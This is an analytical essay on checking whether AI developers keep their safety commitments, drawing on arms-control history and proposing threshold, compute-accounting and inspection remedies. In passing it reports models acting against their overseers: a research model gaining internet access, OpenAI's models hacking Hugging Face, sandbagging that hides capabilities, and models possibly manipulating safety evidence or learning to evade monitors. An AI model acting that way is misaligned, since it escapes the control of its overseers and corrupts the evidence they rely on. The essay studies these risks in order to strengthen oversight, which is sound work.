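Apollo soon had reason to use the right in the last row. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that the limits might prevent a definitive finding. If Apollo later reports that it found no attempts by models to undermine oversight, readers will know to ask whether it had enough access to detect them.

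### Who pays, and who might leak

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, which means holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR meets this requirement fairly well. It says it has taken no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

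Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, is a harder case. Anthropic pays it directly for the work, and Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. That is fair, but until one does, Accenture has much to lose from a finding that angers its client.

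Developers also have reason to worry about leaks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried to reach internal data in May through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. METR (2026) explained in February that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a code name. Every added evaluator gives thieves another target, so a company could reasonably give a few evaluators deep access while refusing most others.

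### What Anthropic's public report left out

An outside review from October shows how much withheld evidence can matter. Three METR staff read the internal version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and assessed its claim that misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. The review predated the new access terms, and the reviewers saw only the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions.

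Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

Anthropic left some examples out of the public report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

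Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples. A detailed account of how monitoring fails could help an attacker, or a future model that learns from the text, evade it. Describing a monitor's successes is less dangerous, so even honest security redactions will tend to make safeguards look better than they are.

The effect can be large. Suppose a reader of the public version thinks the monitoring has a 70 percent chance of being adequate, and that the withheld examples are three times as likely to exist if it is inadequate. Seeing the examples should lower the reader's estimate to about 44 percent, because the odds fall from 7:3 to 7:9. METR could tell readers which way to adjust without publishing the examples, but readers still have to guess how far.

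In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), giving her own view and not METR's, doubts that trusted inspectors are enough. She argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape control. She wants the evidence made public so that researchers can develop such standards. Her argument is persuasive for test methods and results, but less so for security weaknesses or training recipes, which a rival or thief could use immediately.

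### Ways to check an agreement on AI

Companies or governments might also agree to limit how fast they develop AI, and inspectors would then have to check what many large data centres are doing. The main proposals differ in what inspectors would observe and in how developed they are.

| Method | What it would observe | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring of data centres | Buildings, power and cooling | What the chips are doing | Usable now |
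| Compute accounting | Chip-hours spent on each kind of work | Chips outside the records; mislabelled work | Companies could begin now, but determined cheating remains a problem |
| Hardware-based checks | Signed records of what chips have run | Unregistered chips; tampering by the owner | Parts are on sale, but not secure enough for rival states |
| Interviews | What staff know | Coached or mistaken answers | In use on a small scale |
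| Whistleblowing | Hidden projects and false statements | Anything that no insider reports | Some legal protection, including in California |

Hardware-based checks, if they worked, would reveal the least to an inspector. A chip could confirm with a cryptographic signature that a training run had stayed under a limit, without disclosing the code or data. Chip makers already sell processors that can sign records of the software on a server. But in October 2025 university researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could forge such records. Customers use these features mainly to protect their data from a cloud provider or a hacker, whereas under a treaty the inspected party would own the building and have years to try to tamper with the chips.

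Inspectors can learn things from staff that machines don't record. METR interviewed Anthropic employees for its study of acceleration, and OpenAI's protocols include discussions between assessors and staff. Staff may also report a secret project themselves, and the chance that someone does so rises with the number who know about it. If each insider independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting a hidden project in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 87 percent with 200 insiders and 18 percent with 20. The real figures would depend on the country, since an engineer who exposes a state programme may go to prison. AI that automates research would weaken this check, because a company could run a secret project with fewer people.

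### Auditing where the computing power goes

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) is the most detailed recent proposal for compute accounting. Under the proposal, companies would slow AI progress by moving computing power from research on stronger models to other uses, such as serving customers. In one example, a company that has not slowed down uses 66 percent of its computing power to improve capabilities, while one that has slowed down uses 20 percent for that and 51 percent to serve customers.

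The company would log every job, including the chip-hours it used and details such as who ran it and which code and data it used. It would then convert different chips to a common unit, estimate how much capacity sat idle, and have AI systems and staff classify each job. Any job that improved capabilities would count as capabilities work, even if it also improved safety. The company would publish the share of compute used for each category, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the result.

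Random selection makes persistent mislabelling risky. The company would sample projects with odds weighted by the computing power they use. If 5 percent of the power labelled harmless went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 projects would include at least one such project 79 percent of the time. If the share were 2 percent, a single report would include one 45 percent of the time, but a year of reports issued every two weeks would almost certainly include one. The auditor would still have to recognise the project from its description, and a skilled researcher could describe capabilities work as safety work without saying anything false.

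Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic method, but they say additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, a company that reports using 20 percent for capabilities might be using 26 percent, nearly a third more than it admits. If it means 6 percent of the reported figure, the true share would be at most about 21 percent. Either would be accurate enough to distinguish a company that had slowed down from one still using 66 percent. But the 6 percent figure is a projection for the method with those measures added, so it should carry less weight than an error rate measured in trials against people trying to cheat.

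Two of the attacks that most worry Dean and Larsen are doing the work on computers that the records don't cover and classifying it generously. Neither requires an outright lie, so Dean and Larsen want companies to state explicitly that they aren't doing either, first in the frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures, where a false statement can bring heavier liability. The public would see only percentages and some project descriptions, but the auditor might need the code and data behind each job, which are among the company's most valuable secrets.

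### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that such problems make one another worse. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. The logs would help show compliance, but an analyst with good AI tools could combine them with satellite images, power use and hiring records to infer how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly the country could mobilise its chips. A government that fears this would hand over less. The other side would be less certain of compliance, domestic opponents of the agreement would call it unverifiable, and its defenders would ask for more intrusive access, which would increase the first government's fear.

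Each step has a precedent. In the debate over a complete nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but Daley notes that the opponents made the most generous assumptions about how easily a state could build the cavity and hide the work. The US government demanded greater accuracy in verifying the 150-kiloton limit once its preferred method could meet the higher standard.

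Whether this cycle would wreck an agreement depends on how strong it is. In a simple model, each request for one extra unit of access makes the other side withhold something else, which leads to a further request for *r* units. The total request is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.5, the monitors end up asking for twice as much as they first wanted, which negotiators might be able to settle. If *r* is 0.9, they ask for ten times as much, and if it is 1 or more the requests never stop growing. Daley gives good reasons to think that *r* is above zero, but not that it is near 1.

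Other inspections exposed few secrets. Seismic stations improved yield estimates while revealing almost nothing about weapon design, and warhead covers usually let inspectors count warheads without learning much else. Daley wants the same from AI monitoring and calls this property filterability. The inspected side should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on their promises. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage of secrets in six narrow verification tasks, but he does not think it shows that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. Anthropic's arrangement with METR also falls short of his standard, since it relies heavily on trusting the six people with the laptops.

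The argument is also weaker within one country than between rival countries. A government can require a company to accept inspections and can punish an inspector who sells the company's secrets, but no authority has those powers over the United States and China.

For agreements between states, Daley suggests that governments and laboratories start testing monitoring methods together before they negotiate limits. An international group of seismologists did this for the ban on all nuclear tests, and their methods later became part of the treaty's monitoring system. Their work took two decades. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which national agencies or unofficial groups could begin before there is a treaty.

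## What happens once a crossing or a breach is established?

Better monitoring can help governments find a violation, but they still have to decide how to respond. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", that the risk of detection will not deter a state that expects to avoid or absorb the response.

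AI developers face a similar question when they cross their own thresholds, but a crossing is a breach only if the developer does not put the promised safeguards in place.

### Why the injured party may not respond

Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response, as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Restorative measures bring back the situation before the agreement. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Iklé thought restorative measures deterred little, because the violator could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even".

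The argument can be put as a simple sum. Let *G* be the gain from a violation, *p* the chance of detection, *q* the chance that the injured party responds once it knows, and *L* the punishment. If a response also cancels the gain, cheating pays on average when

(1 − *pq*) × *G* > *pq* × *L*

Purely restorative measures make *L* zero, so cheating is worthwhile unless detection and response are both certain. If the punishment is as large as the gain, cheating is worthwhile whenever *pq* is below one half. In that case, a violator that expects only a 40 percent chance of a response will cheat even if detection is certain. Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), an earlier study for the research organisation RAND, likewise made deterrence depend on the consequences of detection.

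Iklé expected a weak response for several reasons. The injured government might not want to endanger "long-term policies which seem more promising and important". Punishing the violator would also mean spending more on defence and risking an arms race, and world opinion would soon forget the offence. Roberts adds that in treaties with many members, a violation may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. Some governments also found it easier to dispute American evidence than to join in penalties.

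### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty, 1972) banned nationwide missile defences. Large radars were the slowest part of such a defence to build, so a state that already had them in the right places could add the rest quickly. Article VI therefore allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". There they could detect approaching missiles but could not track them across the country to guide interceptors.

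In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Work had begun several years earlier. Cloud and long winter nights had delayed the radar's discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site—Arms Issue Symbol*. A press report, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, noted that the site was more than 450 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and that the radar faced northeast, across Soviet territory.

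The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, but it chose the location because of cost. Drawing on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, Michael Krepon explains in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that a legal site such as Norilsk had harsh weather and no infrastructure to support construction. The defence minister and the General Staff preferred to build inland and use space tracking as the cover story. In an internal note of 24 December 1986, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev (1986) acknowledged that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI. Moscow kept denying this in public for almost three years.

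The United States raised the issue of the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1983 and publicly accused the Soviet Union of a violation the next year, but US officials disagreed about what to do. The Pentagon wanted "offsetting violations", the arms control agency wanted old charges settled before any new agreement, and the State Department wanted clearer treaty language. In 1985 the Los Angeles Times observed that the administration had charged the Soviet Union with violations and done nothing about them.

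One reason for the inaction was that the radar did little military harm. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, judge that it was clearly built for early warning and was unsuitable for guiding interceptors. The accusation also helped President Reagan answer critics of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a national missile defence that he had just proposed and that the ABM Treaty would not have allowed. An injured party that benefits from making an accusation has less reason to hurry towards a settlement.

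Moscow made counter-charges about American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain. Washington replied that it was only modernising old radars, though Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit. In a November 1987 memorandum, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (Zaikov, Chebrikov and colleagues, 1987), six senior Soviet officials proposed trading one set of complaints for the other. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. Moscow later made a similar offer in public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. It was in effect asking for a concession on Reagan's missile defence in return for ending its own violation.

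The Soviet explanation had meanwhile lost credibility. Moscow let three members of Congress visit the site in 1987, and they doubted that the radar would be much use for tracking objects in space. Soviet representatives eventually conceded this in the commission.

The United States signed the INF Treaty that December with the radar still standing. But in August 1988, its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* declared that the radar made a START treaty on strategic weapons impossible. The United States also threatened to declare a material breach, which in international law can entitle the other side to suspend or end a treaty.

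American officials had to decide what would count as a correction. Nitze and Timbie proposed two tests in a memorandum to the secretary of state that September, *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*. The site must have no early-warning capability left, and rebuilding it must take as long as the negotiators had assumed in 1972. The Soviet Union would therefore have to destroy the two antennas and the buildings that held them, but it might keep the power supply. In Iklé's terms, this was a restorative measure.

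The Soviet Union stopped construction in October 1988 and offered to turn the site into a space research centre. One ambassador told the Los Angeles Times that the dispute had become a matter of "face" (*Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*). In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted the START treaty, promised to take the radar down without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Dismantling began only around May 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990), almost seven years after the satellite found the site.

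The United States obtained this result by withholding a new treaty that Gorbachev wanted. The pressure would have been much weaker against a Soviet leader who didn't want one. The Soviet Union lost its investment in the radar and some credibility but faced no further penalty, so the case is better evidence that a state can get a violation corrected than that it can deter one.

### What a consultative commission can settle

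The two governments argued about Krasnoyarsk in a standing commission of diplomats and officers, with no judge. An official American account, *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), describes at least two sessions a year in Geneva, in private so that both sides could speak frankly about their weapons. Each delegation followed its government's instructions. By June 1974 the two sides had agreed on detailed procedures for dismantling surplus weapons.

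Under the treaty, the parties provided information to the commission only on a "voluntary basis". The commission could not order an inspection, rule on who was right or impose a penalty. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who disliked it, called it "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and said the problem was violations. He was right about its powers, but the meetings helped both governments reach a common understanding of what the radar was. The two sides never reached a common understanding about Russia's 9M729 missile, partly because the United States did not share its evidence that both series of tests used the same missile.

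A later case shows how much a commission can do when neither government wants a quarrel. START barred Russia from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007, while retiring its old multiple-warhead missiles, Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. A new type was supposed to look different so that inspectors could recognise it, but the RS-24 was essentially identical to the Topol-M. START's commission agreed that Russia would mark the launcher, for example with paint, and attach a red box to the missile's container.

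The RS-24 let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed, so it mattered far more militarily than the radar did. Yet the United States never raised it as a violation. Podvig and Woolf conclude that the outcome of such cases depends more on political commitment to arms control than on the technical facts. The red box preserved the treaty, but it also let Russia do what the rule was meant to prevent.

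### What Anthropic promised, and what it did

Anthropic's declaration of 10 November 2026 settled whether it had crossed its automated-research threshold. The company's resulting obligations are harder to establish, because its Responsible Scaling Policy combines promises of very different strength.

| Strength | What Anthropic says |
|---|---|
| Firm | It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and obtain outside review if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the threshold |
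| Firm, but dependent on competitors | It will delay development if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that it has yet to match |
| Public goals | It will pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, test its models' alignment and improve its own attacks on its safeguards |
| Recommendations it cannot follow alone | Developers should show that neither state-backed thieves, malicious insiders nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

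The policy introduces the plans in the third row with "We will", but Anthropic sets them out more fully in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals the policy calls "not hard commitments". The much stricter recommendations would require controls that even the chief executive could not bypass, and a safety argument that allows for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

Anthropic has to publish Risk Reports regardless, but its promises of outside review and of delay may not apply yet. Both promises concern a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold, and the company based its declaration on future models, not current ones. Read literally, the policy lets the company meet the threshold without having a model that triggers outside review. The promise to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead is closer to applying because it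 also covers a model that the company "will imminently develop", but it requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one too.

Zinner notes that Anthropic said in its filing it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further. The company also warned investors that it might "lose visibility" into parts of its work as AI took over more of the research. Its plan to log and analyse all critical development is meant to address that danger.

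Some of the promised work was already under way or finished. Anthropic had met its goal for attacking its own safeguards on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with reward programmes for outsiders that ran from April to September. METR's six staff also received their access in October. These measures are real, but they aren't evidence that the declaration changed what the company did.

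The clearest later step came on 30 November, when Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause reduces the risk of misuse by customers, but it does not by itself stop Anthropic from using those models for research, where much of the risk covered by the automated-research threshold lies. On 4 December, Kaplan published some of the company's data on progress. The next Risk Report is due by about February 2027.

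Critics wanted more than disclosure. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, and its chair Max Tegmark condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

Anthropic argues in its policy that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that this matters greatly when many of them can build it. The argument has force if careless rivals are close behind. But it would justify continuing past any threshold as long as one such rival remained, and Anthropic itself judges whether one does.

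### A pause without a threshold

OpenAI stopped work sooner and for a different reason. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August.

OpenAI resumed with new controls. Its frontier training no longer has live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

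An incident triggered this pause. OpenAI could act within days because it only had to establish whether a model had reached the internet, which is easier to settle than whether an index has doubled. But an incident comes after a safeguard has failed, whereas a threshold is supposed to prompt action beforehand. OpenAI also decided for itself when the new controls were good enough to resume.

### Who can make a breach costly?

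No other party has the standing over an AI developer that the United States had over the Soviet Union under the ABM Treaty, but four kinds of pressure partly make up for this.

| Pressure | Who applies it | Possible cost to the developer | Available since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Customers, staff, journalists | Lost business and trust | Always |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general, in court | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
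| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on a model or its withdrawal from the market | 2 August 2026 |
| US securities law | Investors and the federal regulator | Compensation for investors' losses; penalties | When a company sells shares to the public |

Reputational pressure can change a company's behavior quickly. Anthropic dropped its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 two days after launch because affected researchers complained. But those researchers were users who knew what they had lost, while people at risk from a misaligned model inside a company may never learn of the danger.

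California's fine is small for a large company. If releasing a model early is worth $100 million, a company that is sure to be fined $1 million still gains $99 million. The European maximum is far higher, at $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, and the Commission can also take away the gain by restricting or withdrawing the model. That combination comes closest to the mix of restorative and punitive measures that Iklé's argument calls for.

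The laws also punish different things. SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to follow its published framework or makes materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic handles its SB 53 duties in a separate document, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically violate that law. Securities law protects people who buy shares, so a company could meet its duty to inform investors by candidly describing a grave danger in its prospectus, without reducing the danger.

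Neither AI law has much of an enforcement record yet. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the Commission had held its powers over general-purpose models for four. SB 53 did not cover the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

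## Which treaty remedies would make AI commitments harder to game?

Because the law so far puts little pressure on large AI companies, much still depends on how they word their commitments. Arms control negotiators found ways to write limits that were harder to get around, and seven of their remedies could go into a frontier safety framework. Fixing definitions in advance is very easy, and a developer could do it now. Inspection rights and a presumption against the developer would prevent more gaming, but a company under pressure would probably drop them unless the law required them.

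### A trigger below the danger line

A developer that sets its threshold at the level of real danger will act too late, because tests happen only every few months, scores can understate a model's capabilities, and safeguards take time to build. A developer can also exploit these delays, for example by putting off a test. A lower threshold provides a safety margin for low scores and for delays, whether or not they are deliberate.

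The protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty set the triggers for its checks below the treaty's yield limit. Seismic monitoring covered tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, a third of the limit, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. There was little time to see how well this worked, because the Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, two months before the protocol took effect, and the United States stopped testing in September 1992.

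The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran based its limits on the time other governments would need to respond. American negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two to three months to at least a year. Making enough for one bomb from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and one of Iran's basic centrifuges does a little under one unit a year. The deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 of these centrifuges. It also capped Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, because a larger stock would have shortened the breakout time.

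International inspectors repeatedly found Iran within the main limits until the United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran began to exceed those limits in July 2019, and by early 2023 a Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days. The deal provided a year of warning while it was in force, but that warning could not keep either government in the deal.

An AI developer can work out its trigger in a similar way. Suppose testers measure a capability on a scale where 100 is dangerous. Their uncertainty factor is 1.5, capability doubles every six months, tests come every three months, and safeguards take three more months to build. The trigger should then be

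100 / (1.5 × 2^((3 + 3)/6)) ≈ 33

The 1.5 allows for a score that is too low, and the power of two allows for six months of growth. Suppose the developer's best model scores just under 33, too low to pass the trigger. Its true level could be 50. By the next test, three months later, the developer has a model at 71, and its score passes the trigger. The safeguards are ready three months after that, just as capability reaches 100.

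If progress sped up so that capability doubled every three months, the trigger would have to fall to 17. Developers have a good reason to build their safeguards early, because they could then raise the trigger to 47.

A lower trigger also produces more false alarms. In this example, a developer with a model at 40 could safely wait for the next test, because capability would reach only 80 by the time the safeguards were ready. With a model at 60, it could not safely wait. The table shows how often the scores would mislead the developer if the errors are random.

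| Trigger | Chance that a model at 40 sets it off needlessly | Chance that a model at 60 fails to set it off |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost none | 99% |
| 67 | 1% | 69% |
| 50 | 14% | 19% |
| 33 | 81% | 0.2% |

At 33 the developer would almost never be late, but it would often pay for safeguards months before it needed them. It could reduce the cost by starting with light duties, such as extra tests, and adding heavier ones as the score rises. A commitment might read:

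> We will begin work on the safeguards when a model scores one-third of the danger level. We will lower that fraction if our models start to improve faster.

The best objection is that nobody knows where 100 is. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its sixfold margin. But a developer can still publish the numbers it assumes for error, growth and preparation time. Outsiders could then point to the numbers that look wrong, which they can't do with an informal forecast.

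### Count what the model could do

A test score records what a model did on one occasion, so a developer can benefit from weak elicitation, sandbagging, or testing a weakened version. Missile makers could similarly shorten a test flight, so the UN's rule for Iraq counted the greatest range a missile's design allowed. That rule was effective against the Al-Samoud 2 while inspectors were there to apply it.

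For AI, the rule might read:

> We will count the best result that any version of the model can reach with the tools, prompts and extra training a capable attacker could afford. We will use at least 1 percent of the model's training compute to search for that result.

The developer has to use computing power and expert time. It also has to create a more dangerous version of its model, which someone could steal.

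A rocket's tanks hold a fixed amount of fuel, so engineers can calculate its maximum range. A model has no such maximum, because almost any model could become dangerous with enough extra training. This is a serious objection, and the only practical reply is to set a fixed budget for that training, as the draft does. The budget is arbitrary, but a developer that has to use all of it can't pass by making little effort to bring out the model's dangerous capabilities.

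Someone other than the developer should do at least part of this work. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggest in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that auditors could briefly train a model to bring out abilities its developer had deliberately hidden. The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging contest suggests that this can work if the auditors have good examples to train the model on.

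### Several measures, calibrated on known cases

A developer that has to satisfy only one measure can tailor its model to that measure. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example for pretraining loss, in which a company trains a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to every Z in the test text, so its loss would be infinite and it would look very weak by that measure. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but subtler ones could be hard to tell from ordinary design choices.

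A single measure can mislead even when nobody is cheating, as pretraining loss did with GPT-4o and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) argues that the share of model development done by AI, and progress in monitoring it, deserve at least as much attention as performance.

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union compared seismic readings with measurements from a cable beside the bomb, and both test treaties entered into force two years later. AI developers have some of what they would need for a similar system. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. A model can't lower these measures by failing a test, because none of them is a test score.

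A framework that uses several measures also has to specify how many must indicate a crossing. Suppose there are four measures with independent errors, and each gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time and catches 90 percent of real crossings.

| Rule | False alarms | Real crossings caught |
|---|---|---|
| Any one measure is enough | 19% | Over 99.9% |
| Two must agree | 1.4% | 99.6% |
| All four must agree | Almost none | 66% |

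Two out of four is clearly the best of these rules, so a developer could promise:

> We will treat a threshold as crossed when any two of our four published measures pass their triggers. An outside evaluator will first check each measure on models whose abilities are already known.

This costs more than a single test, and the numbers in the table hold only if the errors are independent, which they often won't be. A developer that puts little effort into elicitation will lower every test score, so at least two of the measures should come from other evidence, such as computing records or staff interviews.

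Calibration is harder still, because nobody wants to build a catastrophic model to see what it scores. Researchers can partly calibrate their tests by giving a model a harmless ability, locking it behind a password, and checking whether the tests find it. Without calibration, a threshold rests on guesswork. In the pseudonymous forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that assumption, a model scoring 205 would be about 150 times as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra, which scores 169. ptd acknowledges that the conversion is heavily simplified. A specific number is still easier to dispute than a phrase like "significant uplift", but a law would need much better grounds for the number it chose.

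### Definitions fixed before the results

A developer that can reword a threshold after seeing its models' scores can avoid crossing it without hiding anything. SALT II's negotiators guarded against gradual changes by fixing a baseline date. The date held up well, since the dispute over the SS-25 was about secret missile weights rather than the date.

Some AI thresholds already have a fixed baseline. METR's comparison of frameworks quotes OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, which compares a novice using the model with one using the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's compares the expected harm with a baseline that excludes generative AI. Either wording guards against small increases in risk that add up from one model to the next.

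But a fixed baseline doesn't stop a company from rewriting the rest of the sentence with only its own board's consent. It could partly make up for this by promising:

> A change that loosens a threshold will apply only to models whose training starts after we publish the change. For two years we will also report each model's result under the old wording.

Under this rule, Anthropic would have used its August 2026 report to judge its July models by the wording in force before that month's edit. Readers would have learned whether the edit changed the conclusion.

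The extra reporting would take little work. A developer would have to keep applying a rule it had found faulty, which it might fairly object to, but only until its next model. In the meantime, it could explain why it thinks the old result is misleading. If a change tightens a threshold in some ways and loosens it in others, as Anthropic's rewrite of its novel weapons threshold did, the developer should apply whichever wording is stricter to models already in training.

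### Adding up the parts

Developers can also do the same work under another name, or split it into pieces that each stay below the threshold. The test ban treaties dealt with both problems by counting explosions close together as one test and holding peaceful explosions to the same limit as weapons tests. The Missile Technology Control Regime goes further, covering space rockets and drones as well as missiles. NASA's *MTCR SCOPE* sums up this approach as "Capability regardless of name/kind". The regime fared less well than the test ban treaties because the United States eventually decided on its own to treat large drones differently.

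An AI company has more ways to divide its work. It could have an older model write the training data, move effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or link several smaller models into one system. Daley adds that companies could spread a training run across several firms or countries. A clause to cover this might read:

> We will count all the computing power that contributed to a model, including any used by older models, by other companies, or after the first release. We will count models that work together as one model.

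It is hard to decide which work to count, because almost everything an AI company does contributes something to its next model. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, agree, and note that the simplest robust definition would count all of a company's work. But their own definition leaves out some kinds of safety research and product development, so that companies can continue them during a slowdown. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They would also drop some of the exemptions if judges found them too hard to apply.

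It is sensible to care little about how a definition classifies a single activity that uses very little computing power, but risky when there are many. If a rule ignored every activity that used less than 0.5 percent of a company's computing power, the company could hide nearly 20 percent of it in 40 such activities. Any exemption for small activities therefore needs a rule for adding them up.

### Inspection rights with a deadline

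A right to inspect does little good if the host can stall until the evidence is gone. The Iran nuclear deal set deadlines for access to sites that Iran had not declared. If Iran objected to a visit, it had 14 days to reach an agreement with the inspectors. If they could not agree, a commission of the deal's members had seven days to decide by majority vote, and Iran then had three days to comply. While the deal held, inspectors said they had been able to visit every site they needed to.

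Critics objected that 24 days was long enough to clean up a small site. Defenders replied that traces of uranium are very hard to remove. Computer files are much easier to erase, so an AI commitment would need a shorter deadline and a duty to keep records:

> Evaluators may see any evidence we used to judge a threshold. If we refuse a request, an arbitrator we did not choose will decide within five days whether they may see it. We will preserve all relevant records until the arbitrator decides.

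More access raises the risk of leaks, and the arbitrator might order a company to reveal something valuable. A bigger problem is that a company can withdraw a right it granted voluntarily. Anthropic never used its veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but another company might.

A law could remove that choice. In June Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to engage external evaluators. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies can't choose a lenient one. The system would also make evaluators less dependent on being invited back.

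### Presume a crossing when the evidence runs out

If a test has become too easy, or the developer withholds the result, outsiders can't show that a model has crossed a threshold. Under most current wording, the developer benefits from that doubt. The last remedy reverses this:

> If our tests can no longer show that a model is below a threshold, or if we withhold evidence that our evaluators consider important, we will apply the safeguards as though the model had crossed it.

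This would give a company with reassuring evidence a reason to produce it, to avoid needless safeguards. The companies that stayed silent would then be mostly those with bad news or valuable secrets, and a company with secrets could show them to an evaluator in confidence.

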